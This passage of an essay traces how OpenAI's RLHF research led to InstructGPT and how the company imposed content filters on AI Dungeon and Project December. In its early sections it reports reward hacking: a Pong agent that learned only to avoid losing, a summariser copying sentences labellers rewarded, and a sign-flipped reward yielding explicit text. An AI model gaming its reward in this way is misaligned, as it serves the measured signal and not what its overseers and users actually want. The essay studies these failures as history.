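The arguments for 2019, 2020 and 2022 all concern how OpenAI handled people's use of its models. Its alignment research began earlier and for other reasons. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. By September 2020, OpenAI's researchers had published the three papers that led most directly to InstructGPT, none of which used customers' prompts. The work reached customers in early 2021, when OpenAI began testing the first version of InstructGPT in the API.

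If alignment research has a separate history, no single year marks the start of both kinds of safety work. Production reviews and misuse monitoring would date from 2020, when OpenAI first had a service to run, while alignment research would have begun independently of any product. InstructGPT complicates this view because OpenAI's alignment team trained it largely on text from API users, and the company then sold those users access to it.

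### Three papers before InstructGPT

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip as part of a broader project to give AI systems goals that nobody knows how to write down as a scoring rule, such as scrambling an egg. They thought this would help address the concern that a system's objectives might differ from human values. In their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they also called it a step towards practical uses of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score.

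The researchers also tried the method on video games. In one test on Pong, the program got all its feedback early in training. It sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Alignment researchers fear that more powerful systems could fail in the same way, by learning only part of a goal and pursuing it too well.

Two years later, OpenAI's researchers moved from games to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most vividly descriptive one. After about 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred the retrained model's writing to the original's 86% of the time.

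Results were worse for summarisation. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the text it was summarising, and labellers preferred its summaries of news articles to human ones 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

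In a stranger failure, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward whatever text people would like least. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

Ziegler and colleagues considered this kind of training important "both from a capability and safety perspective". It could correct mistakes that ordinary training left in place, especially in dialogue, and it was a step towards safety methods that would require people and AI systems to discuss complicated questions in ordinary language. The paper came out two months after the Microsoft agreement, but its stated reasons were scientific.

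The third paper appeared in September 2020, the month OpenAI announced its production review. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summaries and supervised the labellers much more closely, with detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. They collected more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time when comparing them with summaries written by Reddit users. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries, the figure was 43%.

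Stiennon and colleagues wrote that "longer-term concerns" about misaligned AI were part of their motivation. An invented fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little damage, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

This paper is the best evidence that OpenAI's alignment research had a history separate from the API. OpenAI had been receiving customers' prompts for three months when its alignment researchers published this work, which was based on Reddit posts. The labelling took thousands of hours, so the team had probably planned the project before the API opened in June 2020. The API did not start this research, but we can't tell from a project already under way whether the API would influence the next one.

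Usefulness was also one of the aims from the beginning. Researchers who want a model to do what people intend are working on something customers want too, whether or not they are thinking of customers.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked because it had learned to continue text rather than to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example of a user who asks for a short explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same sort, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since a web page with one such exercise may well list others, but it is useless to the user. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the moon".

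Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the model in three steps. For the moon-landing prompt, they would work like this:

1. A labeller writes a good answer, perhaps a few simple sentences about astronauts in a rocket. OpenAI trains GPT-3 to imitate this answer and thousands of others.
2. The resulting model writes between four and nine answers to the prompt, and a labeller ranks them. OpenAI uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
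3. The first model answers more prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores.

The first two steps rely on human labellers. The third uses the reward model's scores instead of new human judgements.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If two answers have scores r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labellers' choices as well as possible. Ranking nine answers is an efficient way to collect data because it produces 36 comparisons.

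In the third step, the model may find answers that score well but that people dislike. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this with summaries, which improved at first and then got worse as they trained the model harder against the reward model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first step:

adjusted reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

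β sets the strength of the penalty. If β were 0.1 and the new model had become ten times as likely to write an answer, that answer would lose about 0.23 points. The model can still change its behaviour, but only where the gain in score exceeds the penalty.

RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing GPT-3's original kind of training into the third step. They worried that if aligned models were less capable, people would use unaligned ones instead. On this view, an alignment method improves safety only if people want to use the models it produces.

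### Whose prompts, and whose preferences

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a test of recognising and responding to sensitive text. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The prompts came from two sources, and the share from API users rose with each step:

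| Training step | Written by labellers | From API users | Share from API users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The labellers had to write most of the early prompts because people rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. A user who wanted baby names would type the start of a numbered list and let GPT-3 continue it. OpenAI trained a first version of InstructGPT on the labellers' examples and put it in the API. Users then began to send it instructions, which became training data for later versions.

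These prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out text from customers' live applications because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

The waiting list that OpenAI used to control access to the API also became a source of research data. For some of the prompts that labellers wrote themselves, OpenAI gave them vague descriptions of tasks, based on what developers had said in their API applications, and asked for prompts to match.

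### What improved and what did not

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the first group. But none of the labellers had written the prompts, so they could only guess what the customers who wrote them wanted.

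The results for truthfulness are good but uneven. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, Ouyang and colleagues reported in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Later in the paper, they called the improvement small but significant.

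InstructGPT could also give confident answers to questions with nonsensical premises. When someone asked why it was important to eat socks after meditating, its answer was that some experts believed eating a sock helped the brain come out of its altered state, though there was no hard scientific evidence for this.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction. InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

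Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3, or 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. These figures exclude the labellers' pay and the experiments along the way, but Ouyang and colleagues said the total cost was still a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, OpenAI would get more from spending on alignment than from training larger models.

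A business with no interest in long-term safety could reach the same conclusion. By 2022 OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to continue the research, whatever had motivated it.

### Why a better-aligned model still needed safeguards

A more basic argument for separate histories is that alignment research and deployment safety address different problems. A model that follows instructions well will also follow a spammer's instructions. InstructGPT did what the user wanted in most cases, even where that could cause harm. When researchers told it to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

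Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work could make it easier to produce convincing misinformation or abuse. They described alignment as one tool among several. The others they discussed included restrictions on use, monitoring for misuse and rate limits, all of which OpenAI had introduced with the API. Progress in alignment had therefore made deployment safety more necessary and more difficult, which suggests that the two were not a single kind of safety work with a common cause.

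The separation is not complete, though. Ouyang and colleagues counted honesty and harmlessness as part of what users implicitly want, and they planned to train later models to refuse some requests. Such training is a safeguard against misuse, and by the time of ChatGPT, OpenAI was using refusals to do some of what reviewers and filters had done in 2020.

During InstructGPT's training, labellers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, the researchers reversed this order because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. The mismatch arose because they had put off training the model to refuse requests, for reasons that were reasonable. Risks vary by application, so a refusal that suits a children's tutor might ruin a tool for crime writers. They also feared that the model would start refusing harmless requests.

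### How far the product reached into the research

In a March 2022 post on lessons from running the API, OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models were "not originally motivated by commercial considerations" and that their purpose was to make progress on long-term alignment. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the alignment team, and Steven Adler, who managed product safety, helped write the post. They were well placed to know why the models were developed, but they were writing for a company that was selling the models.

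The earlier papers make the statement believable. Paul Christiano, who led the team behind the summarisation paper, co-wrote all four RLHF papers, and he and his colleagues had been giving similar reasons since 2017, so they did not invent a safety motive in 2022 to make a product look better. But the word "originally" limits the claim to how the work began, and the product's influence on the research is easy to find once the API existed.

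The API's contribution to InstructGPT is clearest in the data. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on two large public collections of language tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time in one comparison and 79% in the other. The public collections contained many questions with short, easily checked answers, whereas API users mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming. The alignment team could have continued without the API, but it would have had to find another way to learn what people ask for, and its model would probably have been worse at meeting those requests.

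The product also affected what counted as a good answer. For borderline cases in the final tests, labellers had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a "customer assistant" trying to help them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged drawbacks to learning from customers. A company might want a model that keeps people on its website as long as possible, which may not be good for them. The users whose prompts trained the model were also not a typical sample of the public, because the API's waiting list had started with OpenAI's own employees and was biased towards people they knew.

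Sales had less influence on the funding. By the reported figures, revenue covered only a small part of OpenAI's costs in 2022, so investors paid for most of its research of all kinds. They presumably expected a return, which makes a revenue motive plausible for the company as a whole but doesn't explain why a particular team chose a particular problem.

The product clearly played a part in how people used the research. According to OpenAI, developers "overwhelmingly" preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. InstructGPT needed fewer examples in the prompt, which left more room for other text. OpenAI made it the default in January 2022 and described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The developers' preference is evidence of demand for the finished model, but it came too late to explain why the research began.

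Ouyang and colleagues drew a similar distinction. They noted that companies commonly retrain models on human data before selling them, but said those companies wanted a model that worked well for their own purposes, whereas OpenAI's team wanted to learn how to align general-purpose models. Because the training steps might be identical, an outsider can't tell from the method alone whether RLHF is alignment research or product development, and has to rely on what the researchers said and when they said it.

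On that evidence, the two histories are separate up to 2020 and connected from early 2021. Within months of publishing its work on Reddit posts, the alignment team had a model in the API and was preparing to learn from its users. The API made possible a real change in how OpenAI did alignment research, but the change came at least half a year after the launch and redirected a programme that was already more than three years old. The dividing-line claim therefore fails for RLHF, because the API cannot explain why that work existed.

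### The complaint that the company co-opted safety work

Karen Hao has reported that many of OpenAI's safety staff felt the company had co-opted their work. The complaint makes sense only if the work began with a different purpose, so it supports the view that alignment research and product development had separate origins. It also suggests that when OpenAI described safety and usefulness as going well together, it left out how some of the researchers felt.

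RLHF is the obvious case to test the complaint on. Researchers developed it partly out of concern about powerful AI, but it helped make OpenAI's models popular, and their popularity drew more money and more companies into building powerful AI. The researchers may therefore have made the problem worse.

Christiano answered this criticism in 2023, after he had left OpenAI, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He stood by his reasons for doing the work between 2017 and 2020. He did not claim that all research on RLHF was beneficial, and he warned against equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. One of those was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a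 person judge a question too difficult to judge alone.

A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercialising language models. The critic thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano disagreed, writing that the model underneath ChatGPT was also more capable than GPT-3, and that OpenAI could have got a similar result by training it to imitate good conversations. He also thought that others would have developed RLHF if his team had not.

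Christiano compared two models in OpenAI's API. By his account, text-davinci-002 used supervised training, text-davinci-003 used RLHF, and the difference between them was real but modest. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it unfit to sell. That argument relied on another person's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Christiano's comparison is better controlled, but another commenter fairly objected that a model's average score on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how it will behave when thousands of people are trying to provoke it. For a company selling a chatbot to the public, behavior under provocation may matter more.

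Christiano admitted that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. This weakens his defence, because RLHF was supposed to prepare the way for those methods. The commercial benefits arrived before much of the benefit to harder alignment research, which had to wait for larger models.

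The two also disagreed about John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. The critic thought Schulman cared about safety and would have dropped RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it mainly helped commercialisation. Christiano doubted it because he thought Schulman wanted "to make useful stuff". Since people who know Schulman disagreed about his motives, outsiders should be wary of assigning a single motive to all of OpenAI. Neither suggested that OpenAI had developed RLHF because of its customers.

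By 2025, OpenAI was presenting the connection between products and alignment as a matter of principle, through its policy of iterative deployment. On this view, a customer's complaint that a model ignores instructions could count as evidence about alignment as well as quality.

Product-driven safety work is most effective for problems that users notice. OpenAI warned in 2022 that safety and usefulness would not always go together. More powerful systems might take longer to test and align, which would delay profits, and automated copywriting could help the people who used it while filling the internet with poor text. The team closures that Rosie Campbell described at the 2026 trial fit that warning, because those teams worked on AGI risks that a customer would hardly notice in a chatbot's answers.

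## Who asked for the safeguards

Customers preferred the InstructGPT models mostly because they worked better, which doesn't show whether customers wanted OpenAI's rules, filters and monitoring. The best public evidence on that question comes from two disputes in 2021, in which OpenAI demanded safeguards from developers with popular GPT-3 applications. One developer complied in a hurry and the other refused.

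### AI Dungeon before April 2021

Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the text game AI Dungeon in December 2019. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The first version ran on GPT-2. Within six weeks the game had more than a million players, according to Utah Business.

Some players discovered that the game was good at sexual stories. Others complained that it brought up sex unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon. In the early months, players noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder and chief executive, acknowledged the problem with sexual content within days of the launch. Latitude added an optional "safe mode", and in 2020 briefly tried a filter that replaced the word "rape" with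 "respect".

Players who kept seeing unwanted material might leave, so Latitude had its own reason to want a filter before OpenAI asked for one. But it wanted one that players could turn off. In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that the company would rather help users avoid content they disliked than "clamp down on things".

Latitude began offering GPT-3 to paying players of its game in July 2020. OpenAI used the game in its marketing and, according to Wired, exempted Latitude from the filters it required most customers to use. Wired does not explain why. The exemption is surprising because a game that lets players type anything is close to the kind of open-ended application that OpenAI's production review was supposed to catch.

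### Three accounts of the dispute

In April 2021 OpenAI told Latitude to stop players from generating sexual content involving children. All three first-hand accounts of what happened come from people with something to defend. OpenAI gave statements to Wired within weeks. Latitude later apologized to its players in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, described the episode in an October 2025 essay for the *New York Times*, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*.

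| Question | OpenAI, to Wired | Latitude | Adler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem? | OpenAI, through a new monitoring system, in April | Latitude, which then approached OpenAI, in early 2021 | Adler, while leading product safety, in the spring |
| What did OpenAI require? | Immediate action, and use of OpenAI's filter | Either a new filter of Latitude's own, built very quickly, or OpenAI's stricter one | The essay does not cover this |
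| Which rule changed? | The statements do not cover this | OpenAI prohibited sexual content involving children | OpenAI prohibited all erotic uses, after months of debate |

The two companies may both be right about who found the problem. Latitude wrote that it had noticed stories players had published, while OpenAI could also see private ones as they passed through the API. But Latitude almost certainly knew of the problem before 2021, since players had pointed it out publicly and, according to Wired, staff had already banned people for it. Adler's account supports OpenAI's version, but he worked there and isn't an independent witness.

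The disagreement about the filter may be a matter of timing, since Latitude could have built its own in April 2021 and adopted OpenAI's soon afterwards. In an August 2021 update quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Latitude described what happened when a player's input triggered "OpenAI's filter", so some of the game's traffic was evidently passing through it by then.

Latitude and OpenAI agree that OpenAI imposed the safeguard. Latitude supported the ban on sexual content involving children but objected to the deadline and to the breadth of OpenAI's filter, which would have blocked ordinary fantasy violence. Latitude wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real". Sam Altman told Wired that some content decisions were difficult, "but not this one".

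The wider ban on erotica was harder for OpenAI to decide. Adler wrote that staff were worried about how attached users became to chatbots, especially users with mental health problems, rather than about erotica itself, and that they lacked the tools to manage the risk. He was writing to oppose OpenAI's plan to allow erotica again, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger. But he had already told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI faced questions about AI companions and chatbots acting as informal therapists when it first sold GPT-3. Nothing in his account suggests that a paying customer asked for the ban.

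### The players' revolt

Latitude switched on its filter on 26 April without telling players. Some began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", and Latitude didn't explain why until the next day.

The filter made obvious mistakes, such as flagging the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports one player's account that the filter flagged a story in which a ballerina twisted her ankle and, in another story, blocked a scene of a mother hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted examples of text that the filter had wrongly let through.

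Many players minded the human review more than the false alarms. Latitude's staff read flagged stories, including private ones, and might also read the player's other stories if a flag seemed correct. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases". One player, who had used the game to work through the experience of childhood abuse, said the change was like "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

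A player had just found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, which made matters worse. The player analysed 188,000 adventures from four days in April and found sexually explicit words in 31% of them. Adler's essay cites an analysis, probably this one, that found more than 30% of conversations explicit. If so, the best-known figure for the scale of the problem came from someone exploiting a security flaw, not from OpenAI's monitoring.

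Latitude also banned some players by mistake, because its first system issued bans automatically. It later admitted that it had banned others for text the AI had written. Players found unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to train its version of the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model contained similar material. OpenAI later admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's training data too lightly, which is consistent with Latitude's conclusion. Some players lost their accounts because of choices the two companies had made about training data.

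Within about three weeks, the game's rating on Google's app store had fallen to 2.6, from a high of 4.8. A rival called NovelAI gained more than 6,000 members on its chat server in a few days, before it had a product to test. It planned to use GPT-Neo, an open-source model that OpenAI did not control. This was a small example of Shevlane's point that an API gives a lab control only while users have no alternative. GPT-Neo was much weaker than GPT-3, but some players were willing to accept a worse model in return for privacy.

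In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read players' stories and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send the request to one of its own models instead of blocking it, and the player could continue with slower responses. Players could therefore still write adult stories that Latitude allowed and OpenAI did not, but not on OpenAI's service. OpenAI's agreement suggests that it cared more about what its own models produced than about whether adults could get erotica elsewhere.

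Latitude eventually changed its main AI supplier but kept filtering. According to a later AI Dungeon guidebook, nobody moderates unpublished single-player stories and players face no penalties for them, but the AI still has limits meant to stop it from sexualising children. The game generates several replies so that it can usually show one that passes. Latitude had resented OpenAI's demand for this central safeguard, so keeping it is some evidence that the company objected more to the way OpenAI imposed the rule than to the rule itself, though its new suppliers or the law may also have required it.

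### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, opened a chatbot service called Project December in September 2020, using borrowed access to GPT-3. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* (Mitchell, 2022) describes its design. A visitor paid $5 for 1,000 credits, chose a chatbot and decided in advance how many credits to spend on it. As the credits ran out, the chatbot's text became garbled and the chatbot "died". Rohrer supplied several characters, including a friendly one named Samantha, and visitors could design their own.

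On 23 July 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* published a long article about Joshua Barbeau, who had used the service to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease. New users arrived, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for a larger quota. OpenAI replied that there were "numerous ways" in which the service broke its guidelines. It acknowledged that some users had found Project December valuable and offered to help bring it into line. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, OpenAI set three conditions:

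1. Visitors could no longer create their own chatbots.
2. Rohrer had to add a filter for sensitive topics.
3. He had to install a tool to monitor conversations for toxic language.

Rohrer refused. In an interview with The Register, summarised in Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), he called talking to a chatbot "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person was involved. He called the idea that such chatbots were dangerous "laughable". He also argued that judging whether text is safe requires a thorough understanding of language, and that only GPT-3, the system OpenAI was worried about, had one. But a model such as the one behind OpenAI's content filter can be useful for checking text even if it isn't safe for unrestricted conversation.

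On 1 September Rohrer announced that OpenAI was ending his access, and he told Samantha the shutdown would come at 10 the next morning. By 3 September he had moved the service to a different engine. The Algorithmic Bridge dates Samantha's end to 11 September, but that was probably the date of a later complaint. Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduces a post from that day in which Rohrer claimed that OpenAI was searching customers' prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any accounts that matched. OpenAI did not respond to The Register's request for comment.

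Press coverage may have influenced OpenAI here. The Algorithmic Bridge asks whether OpenAI acted because Rohrer had broken the guidelines or because it feared bad publicity. The press article appeared only days before OpenAI raised its concerns, but Rohrer requested a larger quota in the same period, which would have drawn attention to the service anyway. Press coverage better explains when OpenAI acted than what it demanded, because OpenAI's reviewers had already been encouraging other developers to limit topics, filter text and monitor users.

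For Rohrer, the usage quota worked as a late review. A small chatbot service could run for months without much scrutiny, but its owner had to contact OpenAI to expand it.

### Limits that customers could live with

OpenAI's smaller safeguards caused less argument. OpenAI ran a pilot to learn how it could safely allow longer texts, working with a small number of customers who wanted to do more with the product. These customers helped it find that its caps on output length did little good.

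As a side benefit, rate limits helped customers control their spending. The related usage quotas also made it harder to train a copy of GPT-3 on its outputs. Robin told Shevlane that he thought only one of the largest customers could train such a copy, and that it would have to deceive OpenAI on a large scale. The quotas therefore also protected OpenAI's future sales, whether or not they made anyone safer.

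Customers' influence is easier to see in the rules OpenAI relaxed than in those it introduced. In 2022 OpenAI said it was looking for safety requirements that would reduce risk without "excessive friction" for developers. Later that year it stopped reviewing every application. Adler's adjustments to the content filter made it less of a nuisance, and he recalled that rivals' looser rules influenced OpenAI's own. Customer demand could therefore make safety work more accurate and less burdensome, but sometimes also weaker.

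Pressure to keep the ban on erotica has since also come from people who are not customers. Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would allow erotic content for verified adults. By March 2026 the company had delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The investors may have been worried about harm, their money or both, but their objections show that people with a financial interest in a company do not always want fewer restrictions.

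### Who wanted what

The table classifies the safeguards on the available evidence.

| Safeguard | Who wanted it | Sense of "product-driven" |
|---|---|---|
| Production review, 2020 | OpenAI's staff | Operational |
| Limits on output length | OpenAI's staff | Operational |
| Rate limits | OpenAI's staff; customers found them useful later | Operational |
| Usage quotas | OpenAI's staff | Operational, and probably revenue |
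| Content filter, by April 2021 | OpenAI's staff, and probably some customers | Operational, and partly customer demand |
| AI Dungeon's filter, 2021 | OpenAI's staff; Latitude shared the basic aim | Operational |
| Ban on erotica, 2021 | OpenAI's staff | Operational |
| Conditions for Project December, 2021 | OpenAI's staff, possibly prompted by the press | Operational, and possibly revenue |
| Moderation endpoint, 2022 | OpenAI's staff and customers | Operational and customer demand |

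OpenAI's staff appear in every row of the table. The clearest case of customer demand is the Moderation endpoint, which OpenAI's researchers justified partly by customers' needs in an explanation published more than two years after the API launched. If "product-driven" means that customers asked for the work, 2022 is easier to defend than 2020 as the starting date.

Microsoft is missing from the table. Cameron mentioned the company to Shevlane as a reason to earn money, not as a source of safety requirements. Microsoft later shared a safety board with OpenAI, and it may have privately asked for safeguards before then.

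The law played a small part. OpenAI's early terms prohibited illegal surveillance, and Latitude said it reviewed flagged stories partly to comply with the law. But no regulator or court appears in the accounts of the two disputes. In both, OpenAI enforced its own policy by threatening to withdraw its service.

### Can a safeguard be product-driven if customers resist it?

The AI Dungeon case could be read as evidence that the safeguards were not product-driven. The players hated the filter, Latitude lost subscribers, and OpenAI risked its relationship with a showcase customer. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it would invest in safety even when this conflicted with "commercial utility", and its treatment of Latitude looks like an example.

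But a product can drive safety work even when its customers do not ask for it. Banks check their customers' identities, though few customers enjoy it, because a bank that did not check would soon attract fraudsters. Similarly, OpenAI was generating AI Dungeon's text on its own servers and charging for it, so it had to decide what Latitude's players could write. It had not needed to do so in early 2020, when the game ran on a downloaded copy of GPT-2. The game's problem with sexual content dates from that period, but OpenAI demanded a filter only after the game had moved to the API.

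That comparison is strong evidence for the operational sense, but it is imperfect because GPT-3 wrote better stories than GPT-2 and OpenAI's monitoring had improved by April 2021. OpenAI also had no contract with GPT-2's users that would have let it impose a filter, so its staff may have wanted one all along.

The operational sense of "required" is too easy to satisfy if it covers any work on a product, because the claim can then never be wrong. AI Dungeon ran on GPT-3 for about nine months before OpenAI insisted on a filter, and Project December lasted nearly a year. The service kept working in the meantime. OpenAI needed some way to limit the harm and blame that came with running it, but its staff had a lot of freedom to decide how much protection was enough. Another company with the same API might have accepted AI Dungeon's adult stories, or refused the game in the first place.

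Customers also had different interests. Latitude wanted freedom for its players, but a company that used GPT-3 to answer schoolchildren's questions might have welcomed OpenAI's strictness with a game known for sexual content, since a scandal involving one customer can damage the others. OpenAI could therefore have lost money on Latitude and still expected to earn more overall. There is no direct evidence that it made this calculation, so revenue is only a possible motive.

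Customers probably resisted the safeguards less than the public record suggests. People who lose access to a service complain on Reddit and talk to journalists, whereas a business that wants a stricter filter is more likely to mention it in a sales call. The two disputes show that some customers resisted, but not what most customers wanted.

### Records that would settle the question

OpenAI's correspondence with customers would be the most useful evidence. The case for customer demand would be much stronger if businesses were asking for filters in the summer of 2020, before OpenAI built them, and weaker if most of the early messages were requests for exemptions or faster approval. The dates matter because OpenAI could easily have built a safeguard for another reason and later discovered that customers liked it, as it did with rate limits.

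For AI Dungeon, the emails between OpenAI and Latitude from January to May 2021 should show who raised the problem first, whether Latitude had a choice of filters, and how long it had to comply. Knowing why OpenAI had earlier exempted Latitude would be just as valuable. If the reason was that the game was good publicity, then commercial interest's first effect on safeguards was to weaken one.

If the files show that someone at OpenAI complained about Project December in spring 2021, before the newspaper article of 23 July, that would largely rule out the article as the cause. If the first mention was a message with a link to the article, the press should have a more prominent place in the table.

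If anyone took minutes at the standing meeting on API problems that Robin described, those minutes might record the reasons people gave one another with no outsiders to persuade. Forecasts of lost or gained sales attached to a proposed rule would be evidence of a revenue motive. The contracts with Microsoft could show whether it had demanded safeguards as a condition of its investment or licence. The internal messages from Elon Musk's lawsuit that GeekWire described do not show why staff wrote any particular rule.

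## The departures that led to Anthropic, and what they show

OpenAI's staff argued about safeguards with one another as well as with customers. Between December 2020 and early 2021, the company lost its vice president of research, its vice president of safety and policy, its policy director and several of the people who had built GPT-3. Most of them started or joined Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as more cautious than OpenAI. A common explanation is that OpenAI had begun to put products before safety. If so, the API drove away staff who worried about AGI, though it also created jobs reviewing applications.

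The explanation combines two claims, that the API caused the departures and that products were displacing safety work. The first could be true without the second, since people may resign over a product even if their employer spends as much on safety as before.

### Who left, and when

Steven Adler had been at OpenAI for about a week in December 2020 when his manager, Mira Murati, called him to an unexpected meeting. She told him the company was announcing that day that a group of colleagues was leaving, he recalled on The Cognitive Revolution. Adler thinks that if the group had stayed, his product safety job would have involved a lot of diplomacy between them and the rest of the company.

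The public learned of the departures on 29 December, when OpenAI named only Dario Amodei and mentioned "a handful" of colleagues. Adler put the number of founders at about seven. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin wrote in a *Wall Street Journal* article, republished in 2026 by the Greek outlet To Vima, that Amodei and his sister Daniela left with nearly a dozen other employees. All three figures could be right, because people kept leaving for two or three months. Adler remembered "a moment of freefall" when nobody knew how many more would go.

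The table lists some of the best-known people who left.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Led a team studying how models improve with scale | Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan | Led research on scaling laws, part-time | Anthropic |
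| Tom Brown | First author of the GPT-3 paper | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Studied what happens inside neural networks | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led the team behind the 2020 summarisation paper | Alignment Research Center |

Fortune (2025) gives Daniela Amodei's title. Clark's and McCandlish's roles come from the GPT-3 paper's author list on the website of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. According to that list, Dario Amodei worked on both large language models and safety techniques.

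When Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI lost expertise in building models as well as in making them safe. Amodei, Brown, McCandlish and Kaplan had all worked on making models larger. Christiano should not count as one of the founders, since he left to set up his own research organisation. Geoffrey Irving, a research lead in the safety group, had already gone to DeepMind in 2019, when OpenAI had no product, so the API cannot explain every loss of safety staff in this period.

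### The announcement and the reorganisation

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". This line is weak evidence that products caused the split, although it is often the first evidence offered. OpenAI was passing on what the leavers had told it about their plans, and it gave no reason for their departure. Amodei's farewell to colleagues, which OpenAI quoted, contained no complaint. He thanked Altman and said that they shared the goal of safe AGI. But a company is unlikely to air a dispute with its chief executive in its own press release, so the friendly tone does not show that they agreed.

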